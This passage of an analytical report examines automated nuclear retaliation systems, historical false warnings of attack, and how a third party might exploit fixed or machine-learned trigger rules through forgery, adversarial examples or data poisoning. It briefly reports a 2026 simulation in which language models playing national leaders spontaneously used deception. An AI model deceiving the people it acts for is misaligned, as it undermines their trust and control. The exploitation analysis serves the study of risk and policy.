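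In the system Lowther and McGiffin propose, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, but the software would decide whether such an attack was happening. A forger would aim at that second decision. Their claim that AI would have no authority to decide, because the president would already have done so, is therefore only half right. The software would also match each event to the closest scenario, so if nobody had thought of a catalytic attack beforehand, it would treat one as some other kind of attack. A president could reduce this problem by adding a scenario for one or two missiles of doubtful origin, with an instruction to wait.

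An explosion-based rule is weaker than a warning-based one in one respect, because an explosion has no launch point to help identify the attacker. A smuggled bomb might therefore deceive Perimeter, if it ran without its officers, more easily than a real missile from a third country would deceive a warning-based system. The warning-based system loses this advantage if the warning is forged, because the forger would supply the launch point too. A rule could also require explosions, a matching missile track and the loss of contact together. Such a rule would be very hard to trigger falsely, but a system using it might fail to retaliate against a real attack that began with a hidden bomb.

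Soviet planners thought they could wait because enough of their weapons would survive an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document suggesting that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile missile launchers to survive, and thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Lowther and McGiffin object that absorbing a first strike would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans and perhaps the loss of the leadership. But firing sooner would not stop missiles already on their way. It would mainly save American missiles from destruction and might destroy some that the attacker had held back.

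Specialists disagree about which kind of rule Moscow has followed. Blair says the Soviet Union copied the American policy of launch on warning. Podvig says Soviet procedures allowed launch on warning but normally relied on detecting explosions, partly because Soviet radars would have detected incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has allowed the use of nuclear weapons on "reliable data" of a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and in 2024 Moscow extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this may be meant to leave attackers uncertain and that the basic procedure has probably stayed the same.

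### The dilemma of disclosure

A retaliation system can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but tells nobody about it before an American bomber sets it off. At least one Soviet official understood the problem. In 1985, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's military industry department, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had received too little attention. He wrote that the high command would activate the system in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary".

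The proposal did not win enough support, and according to Podvig the Soviet Union never tried to explain the principles of its command system to the United States. Barrett suggests that Perimeter's secrecy makes more sense if its most important audience was the Soviet Union's own generals.

If a state announces such a system and publishes its conditions for retaliation, it also tells a catalyst what to imitate, a problem the film doesn't consider. A state can deter decapitation without publishing those conditions, because its rival only needs to know that killing the leaders will not prevent retaliation. The state can keep secret where the sensors are, how large an explosion they require and how long the system waits for contact, all of which a catalyst would want to know.

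This works less well for the first condition. Belyakov wanted to notify the adversary when the automatic system was on, and Lowther and McGiffin suggest the same. If the notice is public, a catalyst also learns that the system is on. A private message to the adversary would avoid this unless it leaked.

A state that uses automation to deter a particular act has to reveal part of its rule, because the threat must name the act. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested threats of this kind in three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, humans control the response. In the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment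 of strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would launch if NATO crossed this line, and said whether Britain should cross it.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would fire | Support for crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
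| 117 Members of Parliament, 2024 | About 39 per cent either way | About 9 points lower with automation |

Respondents in the first study were told outright that a computer or Putin, depending on the version, would make the final decision. The second study left out this wording to make the test harder. In both studies, each respondent saw one version, chosen at random. There were few parliamentarians, so each of them saw both versions in random order.

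Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their article on the research. The parliamentarians' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down but did not make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a computer, or may have thought that an automated threat would make retreat easier to explain to voters.

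The results give a state some reason to advertise automation, but they probably overstate the benefit, because respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its rival of this, and Schwartz and Horowitz explain why that would be hard. A state is very unlikely to share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A state might also bluff, claiming to have an automated system to gain the advantage without the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that demonstrating or testing the system could make the claim more believable. But a demonstration might also show a watching third party something about what the system responds to.

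The Estonian threat would suit a catalyst because its trigger is public and warning data alone can satisfy it. A third party that wanted a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would know that it had to make a few aircraft or missiles appear on Russian screens. If the threat were a bluff, the plan would fail because there would be no automatic system to set off, but the catalyst might not know this until it had tried.

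Perimeter gives some idea of how well such secrecy works. Its outline became public because people who had worked on it talked to Western researchers, yet more than thirty years later specialists still disagree about whether the officers have a real choice. Lowther and McGiffin, who want the United States to have a similar system, wrote in 2024 that Perimeter launches on loss of contact alone, without detecting an explosion or needing a decision by officers. A catalyst that believed this description might cut communications and fail to trigger a launch. A state with good spies could learn more, but a small group relying on published accounts would be guessing.

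### What exists today

Perimeter is the only system of this kind known to have entered service. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was working. Lowther and McGiffin cite a later interview in which Viktor Yesin, a retired general of those forces, described it as improved and functioning. Schwartz and Horowitz say more cautiously that it may still be active in some form. In August 2025, after former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online post, Donald Trump announced he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

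North Korea's 2022 nuclear law comes close to a published trigger rule. It calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, but it is unclear whether a machine or officers with standing orders would launch it. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, while Russia has not. They add that other states could hardly verify such a commitment.

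Many people doubt that any leader would let a machine decide whether to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz agree that most would not, because political leaders are often reluctant to give up personal control and the risks of malfunction and hacking are obvious. Lowther and McGiffin admit that even the milder idea of a president choosing responses in advance may seem implausible.

The Soviet case partly supports the doubters. When designers offered fully automatic systems, the high command turned them down, even though it feared decapitation and had the technology. But the same leaders approved a system that would do everything except make the final decision, partly because they disliked giving authority to subordinates. A ruler who fears his generals may find a machine less threatening than a general with permission to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz think claims of automation would be more believable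 from autocrats known to distrust their armed forces, and from leaders who are losing a war and willing to gamble.

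## How people have caught false warnings of attack

If a state keeps people in the decision to retaliate, those people must be able to tell a false warning from a real one. The best evidence that they can comes from false alarms in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, all caused by error or accident.

### The exercise data of 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, collects data from satellites and radars and sends warnings to other command posts. On 9 November 1979, its screens falsely showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive, because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system.

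*NORAD False Alarm*, a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, forwarded by the White House military aide Odom (1979), explains an alarm in which NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that something was wrong. They received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected nothing either.

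Brown wrote that a conference of senior officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. Either time would be short enough to assess a warning of a missile from Russia but might be too long for one from a submarine near the coast.

Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown was in a better position to know than Kimball, although he also had a reason to be reassuring.

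The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of work in its own inquiry had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

### The faulty component of 1980

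NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that its lines were working. The message had the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the false alarms to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, displays at one command post showed 2,020 missiles and those at another showed 9,000, but the figures vanished after six seconds and nobody acted. The 3 June alarm lasted much longer.

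1. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, then quickly 200. Within two minutes, it had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines.
2. Six minutes after the first false display, the figure of 2,020 appeared.
3. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles. It soon showed another 220, all of which had supposedly landed already.
4. After 32 minutes, the officers ended their emergency conference, and a minute later the bomber crews stood down.

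Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the warning for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives three reasons the officers disbelieved it within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and officers at different command posts were seeing different attacks.

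The officers were less successful at ending the alarm. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command's procedures called for readying its airborne command post whenever such a conference was held, regardless of the outcome. The crew followed its checklist, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

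Engineers then changed the software to detect the error if it happened again. When it did, on 6 June, the new software failed to detect it immediately. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. The officers on duty again worked out that the warning was false, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

A false alarm may have nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, recalled that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Odom called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, while Kimball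 dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely, because the figures are close to those on the screens that night and the alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so the details may be unreliable. But if the story is roughly right and the June date is correct, Brzezinski was preparing for war while officers at the command posts already doubted the warning. He had heard the number of missiles but not the evidence that made that number look absurd.

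### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He had no direct way to check the warning, but he judged it false.

Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the warning false. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be massive, so an attack with five missiles made no sense to him. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had also detected nothing after several minutes, though they could not have detected missiles early in flight, when they were still below the horizon. Investigators later found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

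The number of missiles was strong evidence. Suppose, with assumed numbers, that Petrov had at first thought a real attack and a malfunction equally likely. If a real attack would start with about five missiles 1 per cent of the time, and a malfunction would produce a report like this one half the time, the probability of a real attack falls to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 2 per cent.

Petrov correctly judged the warning to be false, even though the political situation gave him reason to believe it. Less than four weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders seriously feared an American attack.

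Blair, the former missile launch officer, called this the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Podvig's account of Soviet procedures suggests more room for error, because Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating. Accounts differ on whether Petrov told his superiors after deciding the warning was false.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

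On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, it looked like a missile fired from an American submarine. They couldn't dismiss it as Petrov had dismissed a warning of five missiles, because a single missile exploding high above Russia might blind its radars before a larger attack.

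Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A missile from a submarine in those waters could have reached Moscow in perhaps ten to fifteen minutes. After tracking the rocket for several minutes, the operators could see that it was heading away from Russia.

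Specialists disagree about how serious this was, and some doubt that Yeltsin ever faced a real decision. Relations with the United States were fairly good, which presumably made an attack harder to believe. But the radar track would probably have been enough to show that the warning was false even if relations had been poor.

### What exposed the alarms

| Alarm | Missiles reported | Time until people judged it false | What exposed it |
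|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | 1,400 | 6 to 8 minutes | Satellites and radars had seen nothing |
| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200, then 2,020 at one post | Minutes | Sensors had seen nothing, and the numbers made no sense |
| September 1983 | 1, then 4 more | Minutes | Too few missiles for a first strike, and a system Petrov distrusted |
| January 1995 | 1 | Several minutes | The track led away from Russia |

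People often tell these stories to show that humans use knowledge no machine has. Petrov's case supports this well, because he relied on his idea of how a nuclear war would begin and his opinion of the equipment, neither of which was part of the satellite system's test for a launch. The American officers in June 1980 also used their judgment about what an attack should look like.

In 1979 and 1995, however, the decisive evidence came from sensors. A computer could compare satellite data with radar data, or work out that a rocket was flying the wrong way. In the American cases, the officers had an advantage because they could deal with a fault that nobody had foreseen. On 6 June 1980, they recognised an error that the software could not, even though engineers had tried to program it to do so three days earlier.

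People could also respond to a warning without committing to retaliation. Strategic Air Command had its crews start their engines, waited, and then told them to shut down. Governments can also recall bombers after take-off, but not ballistic missiles.

These officers routinely sorted out doubtful signals. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers held 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 more in the first half of 1980, to assess launches or other signals that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms in those eighteen months led to the next level of conference, and none led to the highest level, which would have included the president.

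### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. They wrote that the system's electronics had failed but people had corrected the error, and that only trained people could order any action in response to a warning.

In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, Huessy uses the senators' findings to argue that claims of a near miss in 1979 and 1980 are "greatly exaggerated". He notes that nobody had ever convened the highest-level conference, which is good evidence that the June alarms stopped well short of a launch. But the senators' verdict covered only 3 and 6 June 1980, so Huessy goes too far in applying it to the 1979 alarm, which UPI (2019) calls one of the closer calls of the Cold War. The verdict also isn't evidence about the Soviet and Russian cases.

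The GAO, Congress's auditor, was less reassuring. Its *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) says that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". This doesn't really contradict the senators, because a crisis can begin without anyone being close to firing. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with their own alert. An official would say only that he hoped the Soviet system was as secure as the American one.

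The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the outcome depended partly on timing, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument. If a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, American officers might have launched their bombers or done something worse. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one at first seemed as if it might be heading for the United States. If the faulty circuit had failed that day, the false alarm would have coincided with satellite reports of real launches.

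The record also contains only alarms that ended well. If people fail to catch a serious false alarm with probability f, the chance that they catch all four alarms in the table is (1 − f)⁴. This is 92 per cent if f is 2 per cent, but still 13 per cent if f is 40 per cent. Four successes are therefore weak evidence that people are reliable. The evidence is a little weaker still because, if one of the alarms had led to a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to compile the list.

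The details of the cases are better evidence of how well people catch false warnings than the number of successes. If people were bad at it, we would expect some alarms to have come very close to a launch before somebody caught them. But in the two American cases, duty officers seriously doubted the warnings almost at once.

### How many minutes a leader has

American satellites give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles, but warning of a submarine attack can be much shorter. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes an alarm on 3 October 1979, when a radar indicated that a submarine had fired a missile off the coast of Oregon. The radar had detected a spent rocket falling out of orbit. The Pentagon's call woke Odom, who told Brzezinski that it made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

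Brzezinski believed a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Officers took six to eight minutes to dismiss the 1979 alarm, even though this was easy to do because their sensors showed nothing. If they had taken that long during a submarine attack, a president who wanted to fire before the first warhead landed might have had to decide before they finished checking.

A president needs to decide this quickly only under launch on warning, a policy that had critics inside the government. In a 1979 memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. He added that the retaliation would hit empty Soviet silos, and he wanted the option cancelled. Another critique from the Carter administration was that a president could decide in a few minutes but shouldn't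 have to. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis.

The government kept the option of launching on warning anyway. Brown thought it strengthened deterrence by making an attack on American missile silos riskier. A directive under President Reagan said the United States should not rely on launch on warning irrevocably, but should leave Soviet planners uncertain whether it would use it. Huessy argues that American forces can always wait, because enough of them would survive an attack. This is a good argument against firing quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that a frightened president would wait. Several proposals that would give leaders more time belong with the safeguards against provocation.

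### Would people still question the machine?

The officers in 1979 and 1980 had good reason to doubt their computers, which produced false data fairly often. A more reliable system might make its users less careful. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their other instruments were accurate and contradicted it. Officers who made the same mistake in 1979 would have believed NORAD's display and ignored the radars,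 which had detected no attack.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested for automation bias in a national-security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more.

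These experiments make it plausible that adding AI to early warning would make people less likely to catch false warnings, but neither tested warning officers. Officers train for years and know that a mistake could kill millions, while the participants had little at stake. Training might make officers more sceptical, but it might also teach them to follow procedures quickly, as the Pacific Command crew did in 1980.

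### Accidents and deceptions

All these alarms were accidents, so nobody had designed them to pass the checks that exposed them. The faulty circuit, for example, produced different numbers at different command posts. A third party forging an attack would try to make the numbers agree, and Hart and Goldwater's published list of reasons for disbelieving the 1980 alarm shows which checks the forgery would have to pass.

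Suppose a random fault has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of three independent checks. It will pass all three one time in a thousand. If a forger who knows the checks has an even chance of passing each one, the forger will pass all three one time in eight. Officers could catch random faults for decades without learning much about how well they would catch a forger.

The checks would still make the forger's work harder. After the 1980 alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. A forger who corrupted only NORAD's messages would probably fail at that step, and few groups could also corrupt the sensors.

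Repeated false alarms could also make officers less willing to believe a real warning, a danger that Brown raised with Carter in 1980. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. Such doubt would help a rival planning a surprise attack but hurt a catalyst, which needs the victim to believe the warning and might ruin its chances by practising on the live system.

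Petrov's reasoning would help to expose a catalyst that had only one or two real weapons, but a forged warning can show as many missiles as the forger likes. The forger could also show a single missile on a path that made military sense, as the Norwegian rocket's seemed to, and keep it on that path, whereas the rocket turned out to be heading elsewhere. The hoax call of 2008 and the false news story of 2016 were far cruder, yet in both cases senior officials in a nuclear-armed state reacted before anyone had exposed the deception.

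## Whether a fixed rule is easier to exploit than a human decision-maker

Hoaxers have fooled a president and a defence minister with a mobile phone and a badly written website. Since people can be fooled too, critics of automated retaliation need to show that a fixed trigger rule is easier for a third party to exploit than a person is. Their argument has six steps.

1. Designers fix the trigger rule before the crisis begins.
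2. A third party can learn what the rule requires.
3. Meeting the rule is enough to cause a launch.
4. The system does not ask who gains from the attack, and it does not wait for news from outside its own sensors.
5. A person in the same position might ask who gains, or might wait.
6. So a third party that can meet the rule can start a war that a person might have refused to start.

A human decision-maker is harder to exploit than a fixed rule only if they might refuse to act on a warning, so an official who approves every warning is no harder to exploit than the machine that produced it.

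### How well the premises hold

Any rule meant to work after the leaders are dead has to be fixed, because nobody with authority is left to revise it. A fixed rule isn't always easy to exploit, and one that waited a day before acting would be much harder to exploit than a frightened president. But a fixed rule responds to the same evidence in the same way every time, whereas two officers seeing the same screen may disagree. Retaliation, the last of the four links in a catalyst's scheme, was earlier assumed to have a probability of 0.1 in calm times and 0.5 in a crisis. It becomes close to certain if a fully automatic system is switched on and the catalyst has met the rule's conditions.

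The assumption that a third party can learn enough of the rule to exploit it is fairly safe for real explosions but doubtful for forged sensor data. Outsiders know Perimeter's outline but not its exact thresholds, which are secret. A third party with a real bomb may not need them. If the system requires an explosion above a certain size, a large enough bomb in the right place will exceed that size whatever it is. Someone forging sensor data needs to know far more, including how closely the different sensors should agree.

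Whether a third party could trigger retaliation just by meeting the rule's conditions depends on the design. It could in the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose for the United States, but not with Perimeter if the officers in the bunker really can refuse to launch. The risk of exploitation therefore counts against removing the last person who could refuse, and much less against automating the earlier steps.

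The known designs ignore motives and outside news, but a designer could change part of this. A rule could include Petrov's reasoning by ignoring any attack with fewer than, say, 50 missiles. It could also check whether a bomb had exploded in the rival's capital, the clue that the official in Barrett's fictional bunker lacked. However, designers can include only the checks they think of beforehand, and a forger who learned the missile threshold would fake a larger attack. The question of who gains from an attack is especially hard to turn into a rule, because the answer depends on who is in dispute with whom at the time.

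### Why a trigger has no password

Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy knows how a cipher works. A good cipher stays secure anyway because its users share a secret key, which they can change at any time. American launch orders have similar protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) explains that the president's orders travel as encrypted messages, which the forces authenticate with special codes. A third party that knew the whole procedure would still need the codes to issue a false order.

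Engineers can't protect a retaliation trigger in the same way, because the evidence that sets it off comes from the enemy. A president and a missile crew can agree on a code in advance because both want the crew to recognise the order. An attacker has made no such agreement, so the system must act on physical signs, such as the heat of a rocket engine, a radar track, a flash or a tremor. A third party may be able to produce the same signs.

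Keeping a retaliation threshold secret gives less protection than keeping a cipher key secret. A cipher key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all, and a nearly correct guess fails completely. But a catalyst can meet a secret threshold by exceeding it, without knowing what it is.

The computer can use codes to accept messages only from its own sensors. This would stop an intruder from inserting a false message between a sensor and the computer, unless the intruder had taken over the sensor or stolen its codes. It would not protect against a real explosion staged by a third party, because the sensor would be working correctly.

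Leaders could also use a code to prevent a launch, by sending a secret signal at regular intervals to keep the system inactive. Outsiders couldn't forge the signal, but they could trigger a launch by blocking it, and blocking a message is usually easier than imitating one. A test for lost contact has a similar weakness, which is one reason Perimeter also requires an explosion.

### Three sensors and a deceiver

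A system can be very safe against accidents and still easy to exploit. Suppose that it launches only if three sensors report an attack on the same day, that each sensor gives a false report on one day in 1,000, and that the errors are independent. All three will err together by chance once in a billion days (0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001), or about once in 2.7 million years.

Suppose a catalyst has a 20 per cent chance of deceiving each of three sensors. If it needs a separate deception for each, and success with one doesn't affect the others, it will deceive all three in 0.8 per cent of attempts (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one method deceives all three, the catalyst will succeed in 20 per cent of attempts. The table adds a human who must approve the launch.

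| Who approves the launch | Chance accident | Catalyst, separate deceptions | Catalyst, one method for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 day in a billion | 0.8% of attempts | 20% of attempts |
| A human who rejects 95% of false warnings | 1 day in 20 billion | 0.04% | 1% |
| A human who approves everything | 1 day in a billion | 0.8% | 20% |

The figure of once in a billion days assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, but a catalyst would try to make them occur together. Two more sensors would cut its chance of success to about 0.03 per cent if it had to deceive each sensor separately, but the last column would stay at 20 per cent if the same method deceived the new sensors too. The catalyst's chance of success therefore depends on how many different methods it needs.

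A rule that relies on one sensor is even easier to exploit. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz mention the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which was responsible for fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019 without any attacker being involved. The software acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

The well-hidden state considered earlier gains by acting only if its chance of success is above 17 per cent. If it used one method against all three sensors, it would act against the machine alone, but not against the machine together with a human who rejects 95 per cent of false warnings.

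The same human might also refuse to retaliate after a real attack. If he did so one time in ten, a rival planning a first strike would face a 90 per cent chance of retaliation instead of near certainty, which would still deter most governments. On these numbers, keeping the human weakens deterrence only slightly and removes most of the catalyst's chances. But this assumes that he can tell real warnings from false ones. If he refused to act on 95 per cent of all warnings, real or false, the catalyst would rarely succeed, but deterrence would also be weak.

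The human can tell a forged warning from a real one only if he has evidence that the deception hasn't reached. An official who sees only the computer's conclusion is in effect relying on the same three sensors. The Federation of American Scientists warns that nominal human oversight often collapses under time pressure, overload or automation bias. Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green give a wartime example in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. Early in the Iraq War, in 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". If the human in the table rejected only half of the forged warnings, the catalyst's chances would rise to 0.4 and 10 per cent.

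### Hand-written rules and learned ones

The rules discussed so far are ones that somebody could write down. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green describe systems built on such rules as the first wave of AI, in which engineers turn human expertise into if-then rules. Airliner autopilots and nuclear power plants have used these systems for decades. They work well in predictable settings but often badly in new situations, because they can only follow the rules they have.

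In machine learning, a program learns to tell one kind of thing from another by finding patterns in many examples. A trigger learned this way would be harder for a third party to work out, but its owners might not understand it either. Schwartz and Horowitz think that complex and opaque machine learning could be riskier in this respect than a hard-coded system like Perimeter. Owners can at least read a hand-written rule and look for cases that nobody considered.

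Learned systems also have their own weakness, which is that somebody can alter an input, often very slightly, so that the program misclassifies it. Such an input is called an adversarial example. In the standard demonstration, a researcher makes tiny changes to a photograph. The picture looks the same to a person, but the program confidently identifies it as something else. The equivalent in early warning would be a signal that looked harmless to an analyst but the software classified as a missile launch.

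In 2019, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green wrote that there was no known solution to the problem of adversarial examples. Researchers have proposed many defences, and others have broken most of them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this as a persistent cycle. Early work showed that attackers could evade all ten detection methods tested. Of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, seven only made the program's weaknesses harder to find, and critics defeated all seven. A later group broke all thirteen defences it examined from 2018 to 2020.

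Most of these defences failed against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the particular defence, as a catalyst's would probably be.

The best-tested defence is adversarial training, in which engineers include altered examples in the program's training. According to the same review, this makes programs more robust, but it is harder to apply to larger models and doesn't carry over well from one kind of attack to another. Other defences are mathematically guaranteed to work, but usually only against changes too small for a person to notice. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

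Adversarial training makes a program harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting a hardened program's accuracy without comparing it with an ordinary program's. The loss of accuracy might be acceptable in a retaliation system. Suppose that hardening the three sensors in the illustration doubled their errors to two days in 1,000. They would then err together once in 125 million days, or about 340,000 years. This increase in errors would matter little if hardening greatly reduced the catalyst's 20 per cent chance, though the hardened sensors might also miss more real attacks.

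Most of this research concerns images, and the researchers can often inspect the program or test it repeatedly. A catalyst would rarely have a copy of a secret military program, and it would have to change what reached a satellite in orbit or a radar on a guarded base. The findings don't show that anyone could fool a nuclear warning system this way, but they do mean that a government could not honestly rule it out.

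Data poisoning happens earlier, when somebody tampers with the examples a program learns from so that it learns the wrong thing. The Federation of American Scientists lists it among the dangers of adding AI to nuclear command, but there is no public case of it happening to a nuclear warning system. A catalyst would need access to the training data, perhaps years before the crisis, and the poisoned program would still have to pass its tests. Those tests are less reassuring because, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out, there are no data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack.

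Selective data can skew a program's assessments without any sabotage, as happened with the Soviet program VRYAN. The KGB built it to compare Soviet and American power and determine when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States was seeking first-strike superiority, and the program's assessments then reinforced this belief. In 1983, the Soviet Union allegedly put forces on higher readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise, because it feared that the exercise was cover for an attack. This wasn't data poisoning in the strict sense, because VRYAN followed a model that people had designed. But if a third party had offered a few false reports, the officers would have been eager to pass them on.

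Unlike both kinds of trigger, a large language model could consider who gains from an attack. This would answer part of the critics' argument but make the system less predictable. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, researchers in early 2026 had three such models play national leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis, and all three spontaneously used deception. A simulation reveals little about how a real system would behave, and newer models may act differently. The same forgeries that fool a human official could also mislead a model that read the news before deciding.

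### Corrupted data and hacking

In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied to Lowther and McGiffin's original proposal. O'Brien argued that an automated system's data would be least reliable when it mattered most. Before a crisis, an adversary has a strong incentive to flood intelligence sensors with false information, if only to hide what it is doing. Once fighting begins, the satellites and communication networks that supply the data are vulnerable to attack, and many serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones.

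Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the computer that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. O'Brien thought this a poor comparison. Go is extremely complicated, but nobody disputes where the pieces are. A retaliation system would have to work out what was happening as well as the best response.

His argument concerns an adversary, but it applies even more strongly to a third party. Two powers at war would be jamming and destroying each other's sensors. A catalyst could wait for this and add one false signal to the confusion, which would take less skill than in peacetime.

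How easily an automated system can be exploited depends heavily on what it does when data stop arriving. If it treats silence as a sign of attack, every broken link brings it closer to launch. If it treats silence as missing information, a real attacker might prevent retaliation by destroying the links first. O'Brien saw a similar problem with a system that tolerated suspicious incidents. It would be safer, but it might handle a real attack no better than the people it was supposed to replace. He also conceded that people alone would struggle with such data, so his argument shows that the task is hard for people and machines alike, but not that a machine would always do it worse.

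Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hostile states or non-state groups could hack an automated system "to try and start a nuclear war between their enemies". They also mention another possible aim, weakening a country's ability to retaliate.

War games provide some evidence that people would try to exploit weaknesses in nuclear command systems. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a series of games that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. In a tense crisis, many players who had a way to exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command network used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

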